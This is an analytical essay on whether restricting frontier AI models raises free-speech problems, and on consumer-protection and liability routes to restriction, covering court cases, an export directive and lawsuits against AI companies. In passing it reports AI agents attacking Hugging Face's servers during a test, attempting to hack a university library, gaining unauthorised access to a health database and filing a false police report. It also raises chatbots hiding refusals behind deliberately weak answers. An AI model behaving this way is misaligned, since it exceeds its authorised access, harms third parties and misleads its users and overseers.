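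Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech is. He thinks the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The company had avoided claiming to be the speaker, and he believes it lost some of its best arguments as a result. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that the ruling broke with a long tradition of protecting new media. The ruling is a weak precedent because it was one trial judge's preliminary view, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) closed the case in January after the parties settled.

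Developers could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to claim that they are the speakers. The case concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both disputes back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to display and in what order. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would still be true if a company simply told a language model to remove "hateful" posts, since perhaps no human would then have chosen to exclude any particular message. The Florida judge thought the chatbot's output was closer to Barrett's example.

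Some of a chatbot's behaviour reflects human choices. A developer that trains a model to present both sides of the abortion debate has made an editorial decision, as a newspaper might. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even software that only makes predictions can express its owner's values. For instance, a company that wants less polarisation might design its feed to promote posts that political opponents both like. But when a model explains photosynthesis to a student, nobody at the developer has decided what that answer should convey. The developer therefore has a good claim to be speaking through its general policies, but not through most of the model's individual answers.

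Users have a better claim, because it doesn't depend on who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of American readers, not foreign authors. People also use models to express themselves. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text people produce with a model, even if the wording surprises them, but does not give the model rights of its own. They want the government to restrict dangerous AI, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate this legal obstacle.

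Legal scholars have not settled the matter. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content, but also cites Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who doubt that AI outputs are expressive acts. Their doubt is most persuasive for agents. When OpenAI's agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, they were not expressing anything to anyone. The first two premises are therefore probably true when a model answers questions or drafts an essay and false when it breaks into a computer, and a frontier model can do both.

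### Is withholding a model a prior restraint?

The Supreme Court has almost never accepted a prior restraint on the press. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

Eight years later, the government did persuade a trial judge to block part of an article. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren forbade *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to publish the technical parts of Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but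 he feared that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that the magazine could publish the article later if he was wrong to stop it, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

No higher court reviewed his reasoning. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

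This case is the closest precedent for withholding a model because of a possible catastrophe, and both sides can cite it. Warren allowed a restraint without proof that disaster was certain. But he relied on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had specifically authorised such injunctions, and Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. He could also read the article and identify the dangerous passages, whereas a model has no fixed text to review. An order withdrawing a model blocks harmless output, such as recipes and history lessons, along with any instructions for an attack.

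Withholding a model also might not be a prior restraint, because users can still express the same ideas by other means. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the books were not the reason for it. But in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. The tax did not depend on the opinions newspapers published, but it singled out the press and fell mostly on a few large newspapers.

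A government that withdraws a model to prevent cyberattacks can compare itself to the officials who closed the bookshop. Its critics can answer that a tool millions of people use for writing is more like paper and ink. The government's comparison is better than the critics' when the danger comes from what the software does, but not when it comes from what people read.

Mark and Scher distinguish bans on particular speech from licensing systems. They expect courts to treat a law that made AI research papers classified as a ban on speech, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think courts would probably accept a requirement to get approval before releasing a model, if the procedure protected applicants. The classic example of such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films before cinemas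 could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly, a court to rule quickly, and the censor, not the cinema, to prove its case.

If they are right, the fourth premise is too strong for most restrictions on models. A less strict test applies when a rule has a purpose unrelated to expression and limits speech only as a side effect. The government then needs an important reason and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals is important, so a dispute over a withdrawn model would probably depend on whether blocking some requests, or a shorter delay, would have been enough.

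### Rules about what software can do

Defenders of restrictions reply that they want to control capabilities, not ideas. Courts have had to draw this line for ordinary software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but American export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers used source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code, the version a computer runs. The opinion has been influential but is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

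The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, still cites his case for the principle that "code is speech". Other courts have accepted this principle with a qualification. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

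This reasoning works well for a rule that a model may not run attacks on the internet without supervision, but less well for biology. An explanation of how a virus enters human cells is the same whether it helps a student pass an exam or helps someone make the virus more dangerous. A rule against giving that explanation applies because of what the words convey, even if the rule's purpose is practical.

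The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorist list how to use international law peacefully. The government argued that it was only regulating conduct, namely support for terrorists. The Court disagreed because whether the activists broke the law depended on what they said. It applied a stricter test but still upheld the ban. Courts might also uphold a rule against teaching dangerous biology, but the government would have to defend it as a restriction on speech.

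Security research is a harder case still, because the evidence for a claim can also be a working tool for an attacker. To convince a company that its software has a flaw, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits it. A demonstration of this kind helped bring about the withdrawal of Fable 5. The government could restrict programs that work against unpatched systems and still allow descriptions of the flaws, but a capable model can turn a good description into a program. Just Security raises the same difficulty for export law, since frontier models can probably produce controlled technical information, such as code for missile guidance, on request.

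Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, although publishing them looks most like publishing a book, since the developer gives the same file to everyone. They argue that weights instruct a machine, as object code does. People discuss training algorithms, which are written in readable code, but nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one.

The fact that people cannot read a model's weights does not settle whether restricting them is censorship. Nobody can read the file that stores a song either, and a government that banned the file would be restricting music. A better distinction is that the song file contains one particular work, whereas a model's weights can produce almost any text and also operate a computer. Researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish what they find, so a rule against open weights would restrict some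 communication between scientists, even if its aim was to keep a hacking tool from criminals.

Lawmakers could ask whether the harm they want to prevent requires a person to understand a message and then decide to act on it. If it does, the rule restricts speech, and they should expect to justify it as a speech restriction. If the software can do the harm itself, they are regulating a machine. Under this test, much biological advice is speech, autonomous hacking is the action of a machine, and exploit code is somewhere in between.

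### The June directive

As written, the directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not concern opinions. Critics object to its breadth and secrecy, and question the government's motives.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June. In it, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. The department did not explain which military uses the models made possible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on particular dangerous outputs, and on all access to the model. The directive apparently took the last and broadest approach. A court that required the restriction to closely match the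 danger would probably have found it too broad.

Export law already makes some allowance for free speech. The Commerce Department's rules exempt widely published software, and the law behind many American sanctions exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the models and their outputs were informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on that argument had been reported by early December.

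The most serious accusation is that the government was punishing a critic. In February, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors not to do business with it. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favour in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

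To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the sanctions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, but the judge found that it had not proved this. The government's own memorandum justified the designation partly by the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic's technology essential to national security days before he called the company a risk, and soon afterwards an official told the company that a deal was very close.

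The judge wrote that the government could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for criticising it. Her ruling protected Amodei's public statements. It did not decide that Claude's output was speech, and it did not concern the June directive. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that a narrower case about a different supply-chain rule was still pending in an appeals court.

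The ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect the same motive in June. According to EFF, other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. But officials had also received a specific report about Fable's safeguards, and two weeks later they got OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the military, to hold back GPT-5.6. The public evidence justifies investigating the motive for the directive, but it doesn't establish that the directive was retaliation.

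### Requests that a company obeys

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request, so there was no order for it to challenge. The Supreme Court has recognised that officials can censor without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors withdrew the books. The Court treated the notices as a system of prior restraint, even though the commission could not ban anything itself.

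*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same idea to a financial regulator. The NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop the group after a school shooting and had told one insurer that she would overlook other violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise a view and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not coerce companies to punish or suppress it. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

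By these measures, the request to OpenAI is a borderline case. The government had just shown its power over Anthropic, and OpenAI complied under protest. But there is no public evidence of an explicit threat, and officials gave a security reason unrelated to any opinion. *Vullo* fits poorly unless the request was meant to suppress a view that officials disfavoured. *Bantam Books* fits better, but only if withholding a model counts as restraining speech.

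Users would find such a request even harder to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that pressure from the Biden administration had led companies to restrict their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the restrictions or would cause more. A GPT-5.6 customer would face the same difficulty, since OpenAI said it had its own reasons for supporting a phased release. If the company also prefers not to sue, a court may never review an informal restriction.

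### A company's own refusals

If a developer decides on its own that its model won't discuss a subject, the First Amendment does not help the user, because it limits only the government. It may protect the developer. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised. A law forcing chatbots to answer political questions might be struck down for the same reason.

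Philosophers use "private censorship" for cases where a company affects speech much as a government can. Brown discusses the view that a social media company that controls a public forum takes on a moral duty to respect free expression. The idea applies only partly to chatbots. Someone refused by one chatbot can ask another, search the web or run an open model, so one company's refusal does little harm. If three or four companies refused the same lawful question and no good open model existed, the effect would be much closer to a ban.

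The reason for a refusal matters too. A model that will write an essay for one side of the abortion debate but not the other favours an opinion, while a model that won't give anyone instructions for making nerve gas does not. Either kind of refusal is worse when it is concealed. Brown argues that hiding a post from other users' feeds can need as much justification as deleting it. A chatbot can similarly hide a refusal by giving a deliberately weak answer. A user who gets an open refusal can look elsewhere, but one who gets a weak answer without explanation may believe it is the best available.

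### Rules about political answers

China's rules for chatbots are clearly censorship. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to undermine state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, so the state can intervene before users see anything.

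A technical standard from 2024 turns these values into a test. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether, because the model has to give acceptable answers to some political questions. People outside China can undo some of this in open models. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

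Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies sell to the public. These models must follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke the rules, the developer must pay to remove the model.

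A government can decide what its own software tells its staff, just as it can choose what its press officers say. But the order is hard to call neutral, because it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that models should not promote and names no conservative equivalent. The majority in *Moody* held that a state may not change private companies' speech to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance. If the order applied to every model on the market, it would be very vulnerable to a challenge on that ground.

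The government's choice of which AI models to buy could still affect the public indirectly. Training separate models for the government and everyone else is expensive, so a developer might give everyone the version that officials prefer. The ruling for Anthropic helps show where purchasing becomes censorship, because the judge distinguished choosing a supplier from using state power to make an example of one. An agency is acting as a customer when it rejects a model because of its political answers, but officials would be acting as censors if they threatened the developer's other business over those answers.

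The order also shows why it matters whether a model's output counts as speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that without free-speech protection, the government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. Some people want chatbots to have no such protection so that injured users can sue more easily, but this would also remove a defence against political control. Courts could avoid this trade-off by protecting a chatbot's statements of opinion while holding the company liable for dangerous design. The Florida judge tried to do so by allowing product-liability claims about matters such as missing age checks, though Goldman thinks designing an app is itself a form of expression.

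### Safeguards that both sides accept

People who disagree about how much to restrict AI often agree about how a government should do it. EFF, which opposed the June directive, accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if the rules are "rational and evenhanded". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block a model on only four grounds: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Such narrow grounds would keep officials from withdrawing a model because of its political slant.

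Any restriction on an AI model should come with published reasons, since an official could describe almost any model as a cyber risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain publicly what threat it saw, how a company could remove it and whether other models might face the same restrictions. If some details have to stay secret, a court can read the secret evidence privately and publish its reasoning, as Judge Warren did in 1979.

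Defenders of restrictions also accept review by someone other than the officials who issued the order. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objected that the government had chosen the "least answerable instrument it had". War on the Rocks likewise blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the government's claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. Review has to be fast to be useful. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, but the final ruling on the February sanctions took six months, though the judge had temporarily blocked them much earlier. Officials also have to obey the result, and *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026) predicts that they would work around or ignore rulings on AI that they considered unacceptable.

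Protection against political favouritism is the hardest safeguard to write into law, because an official with a bad motive can still have a good reason to restrict a model. Amodei asks for this protection but does not specify how it would work. One method is to apply the same test to every model with similar capabilities and publish the results, so that a company can show whether its rivals were treated more leniently. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, but it had to run the tests itself, after the government had acted.

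## Consumer protection as a reason to restrict AI

Officials who want to restrict an AI model can use consumer law instead of export controls. Governments already use it to take unsafe toys and fraudulent loans off the market, and to use it on AI they would not have to prove that AI might end civilisation.

Consumer law exists because buyers often can't protect themselves. A seller may lie about a product, the product may have a hidden defect, or the buyer may have no practical way to avoid a harm. Under American law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Many other harmful practices count as unfair.

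### The unfairness test

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The words "or is likely to" let the agency act before anyone is hurt. In 2023 the agency used the test against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using an AI facial recognition system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

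The table applies the test to three uses of AI.

| | Companion chatbot used by children | Released model that helps attackers | Training of a system not yet on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Yes, if the chatbot contributes to self-harm | Yes, if the model made a difference to the attack | Possible if the system escapes, but hard to estimate |
| Could victims avoid it? | Often not, and parents may not know | No; most have never used the model | No; most do not know about the training |
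| Do the benefits outweigh it? | Probably not, if a safer design would keep most of them | Depends on how much the model helps defenders | Nobody can say with confidence |

### Children and chatbots

A companion chatbot simulates a friend or partner. Consumer law fits this case well because a 12-year-old can hardly judge whether an affectionate program is manipulative. But it is difficult to prove that these chatbots cause harm. Unhappy teenagers may seek them out, so a link between heavy use and self-harm doesn't show which caused the other.

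On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading the public about its safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Support for restricting AI companies therefore extends beyond the president's opponents.

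OpenAI replied that it had built protections for each age group and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe version.

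Florida sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a court order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing models without independent guardrails. The request was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

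Existing law mostly regulates how chatbots treat children rather than barring children from using them. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would instead ban minors from using companion chatbots.

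Some companies have set stricter limits themselves. In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The mother of a 14-year-old had sued the company after his suicide. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, while OpenAI allows users from the age of 13.

An age limit also affects adults, because the company has to find out who is a child. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and software that guesses whether a user is an adult is right 95% of the time. The software would let through 5,000 minors and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. Those adults could prove their age with an identity document, but they would give up some privacy.

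### People who never bought the product

The victim of a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker, but the FTC has protected people who weren't a company's customers before. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let users create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to steal from other people's accounts. A federal appeals court held the website's owner responsible for an unfair practice, even though the fraudsters had committed the thefts and many of the victims had never dealt with the company.

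A developer that releases a model with poor safeguards resembles the website's owner in some ways. But the website kept creating cheques despite many complaints about fraud, whereas most people use AI models lawfully. The FTC has also retreated from a broad view of responsibility for misuse. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it cancelled the resulting order, concluding that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

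As in the dispute over Fable 5, it also matters whether attackers could use another model instead. The claim of unfairness is much stronger when a developer knows that its model gives attackers a new ability and could block it cheaply.

Consumer protection law is even harder to apply to training. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI's subscribers were not the ones at risk. *Neovi* suggests that the law could protect outsiders, but the FTC would have to show that further training was likely to injure people, then weigh that injury against the benefits of a system nobody has used. The unfairness test doesn't specify how to compare a small chance of catastrophe with a probable medical advance.

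### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026. It disclosed the investigation on 30 September, a day after the leading companies signed the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). An agency spokesperson later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

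The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC had announced no charges by early December.

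The request for marketing materials suggests a deception claim, which is easier to prove than unfairness. If a company advertised thorough safety tests that its own staff considered inadequate, the FTC could prove this from documents, without forecasting what future models will do. But the company could usually comply by changing its advertising. A developer that warned customers that AI might kill everyone would not be deceiving them about that risk, however dangerous its work was.

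Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who argues that the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. That would be quicker than waiting for Congress and would not let the companies write their own rules. But the FTC would still be using a general law about business practices to decide how fast AI should advance.

### The suit to stop frontier development

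On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite its name, it does not apply only to disputes between competitors. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

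- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health. This claim helps address harm to people who aren't customers, because anyone in the community can be a victim. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to hack a university library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

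The plaintiffs quote company leaders at length, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The companies issued these warnings publicly, so the warnings would be hard to use as evidence of deception. They are more useful for showing that the companies knew of a danger and carried on.

The non-profits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided it does not spend that time preparing the lawsuit. The non-profits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the companies' models.

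Stopping all frontier development will be much harder to justify than requiring safer tests. The hacking incidents are evidence that companies should contain their agents better, but not that every new model will cause a catastrophe, and judges normally try to match an order to the harm. California courts can also decline a case under this law if deciding it would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs to a legislature or agency. They might well do so in a case about the worldwide race to build AI.

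The companies had not answered the complaint by 13 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Litigation may still affect companies before a judgment. Claims Journal reports that, after Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards. The statement does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

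### Is liability enough?

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. A plaintiff can try to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under product liability, the plaintiff tries to prove that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and in many cases does not have to show that its maker was careless.

Tort law protects strangers more readily than consumer law does. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court let people in another car sue the maker of a defective one, reasoning that bystanders, who cannot inspect the product, need more protection than buyers. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot counts as a product. A European Union directive resolves this for member states by treating software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on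 the market after 9 December 2026.

Zuckerberg and Sacks think liability already gives AI companies enough reason to be careful. Supporters of this view can add that a developer knows its models better than any official does, so it can find the cheapest way to prevent damage, while regulators might require expensive tests that make little difference.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) describes the limits of the consumer protection argument. Liability gives companies too little reason to be careful when they could not pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Regulation works poorly when officials know much less than companies about the risk. Both problems affect frontier AI. Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is often best.

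Insurance could cover damages that a company cannot pay, but probably not those from the largest disasters. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk.

To address this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable disaster. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company worth $100 billion can lose only a tenth of the full damage, so its expected cost is $10 million. If the practice also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, an extra award of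 $9 billion in that case would add the missing $90 million to the company's expected cost.

The proposal would give companies a reason to avoid disasters they could never pay for. But courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. A $9 billion award for a hack that cost its victim $1 million would be 9,000 times the loss. Without a new statute or a change in that doctrine, liability is much better suited to harmful chatbots than to the rare catastrophes that worry supporters of a pause. Governments would also need rules that apply before such catastrophes happen, such as safety licensing.

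### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order barring OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country. Pollicino and De Gregorio's *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* calls Italy the first Western country to block the chatbot. The Garante acted under privacy law, but its concerns overlapped with those of consumer law.

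In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but it did not check users' ages. A fault on 20 March had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

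In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a different legal basis for it, and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct or delete false information about them. It had to ask users their age when service resumed, plan a stronger age check, and run a publicity campaign. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

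The Garante obtained protections for non-customers quickly, but it may not have needed to cut off millions of people to get them. Pollicino and De Gregorio question whether the measure was proportionate and point to the lack of European coordination. A deadline backed by a fine might have produced the same changes, though perhaps more slowly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), economists at Monash University in Australia, used the ban to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. They compared the change in Italian users' hourly output with the change among users in other European countries over the same days, a method known as difference-in-differences. The difference between the two changes measures the ban's effect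 if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose at once, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The economists concluded that programmers had lost time finding ways round the block and then gone back to work. Losing half of two days' output is equivalent to losing one working day, or about 6% of the working days during the ban.

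Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their work as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT often made mistakes that beginners failed to notice. The ban affected the two groups in opposite ways, so the first study's average fall of 50% is a poor estimate of the effect on programmers in general.

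*Beyond Code* (2025), a study by another research team, found a smaller loss, an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the ban. The researchers warn that people who got round the block make its effect look smaller. For example, if a third of the affected developers did so and lost nothing, the same result would imply a fall of about 13% among the rest.

These studies provide little evidence about the effects of a long ban. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, was still available. Four weeks was too short for companies to reorganise their work or for new programmers to learn different skills. GitHub activity also doesn't measure whether the ban improved privacy or protected children. The studies do show that a national block can disrupt some users while many others evade it. Blocking a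 product that people now rely on at work could be much more expensive.

### Does restriction hurt consumers?

Opponents of restriction argue that it raises prices, reduces choice and takes away useful services, which harms the people it is meant to protect. The subscribers in the antitrust suit over pacing make a similar claim about slower development.

Compliance costs can reduce competition. If a safety review costs $10 million, a company with 100 million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while one with 100,000 customers pays $100. The smaller company may have to close, which would let the larger one raise its prices.

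Drug regulation provides some evidence that restrictions can deprive people of useful products. In 1962, the United States began requiring proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But other economists have attributed part of the decline to other causes. Cautious regulators had also kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, from going on sale in the United States.

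Lower prices are also a poor measure of benefit when non-users bear some of the cost. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month and causes an average of $3 of damage a month to people who do not use it. A safeguard that costs $2 a month and prevents the damage would raise the price to $22 but save society a net $1 a month per subscription. Subscribers would be worse off only because other people had previously borne part of the cost of their use.

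How much consumers lose depends on the restriction. A limit on training leaves existing products on sale, so consumers lose only the improvements they would otherwise have had. Withdrawing a product takes away something they already use, and some people may depend on it for medical advice or company. Regulators can reduce that loss by first requiring safeguards or an age limit. They can also exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, which would preserve some of the competition that keeps prices down.

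## National powers to license, test and stop AI systems

Consumer law lets governments act against harmful AI products, but it gives them no clear way to decide whether a company may release a frontier model. By early December 2026, the European Union had a law for that purpose, three American states had narrower laws, and Congress was considering rival bills.

Governments have six main instruments:

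- **Disclosure duties** require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.
- **Mandatory testing** requires them to let outsiders examine a model.
- **Pre-release approval** keeps a model off the market until an authority permits it.
- **A power to block through a court** lets officials ask a judge to stop a model.
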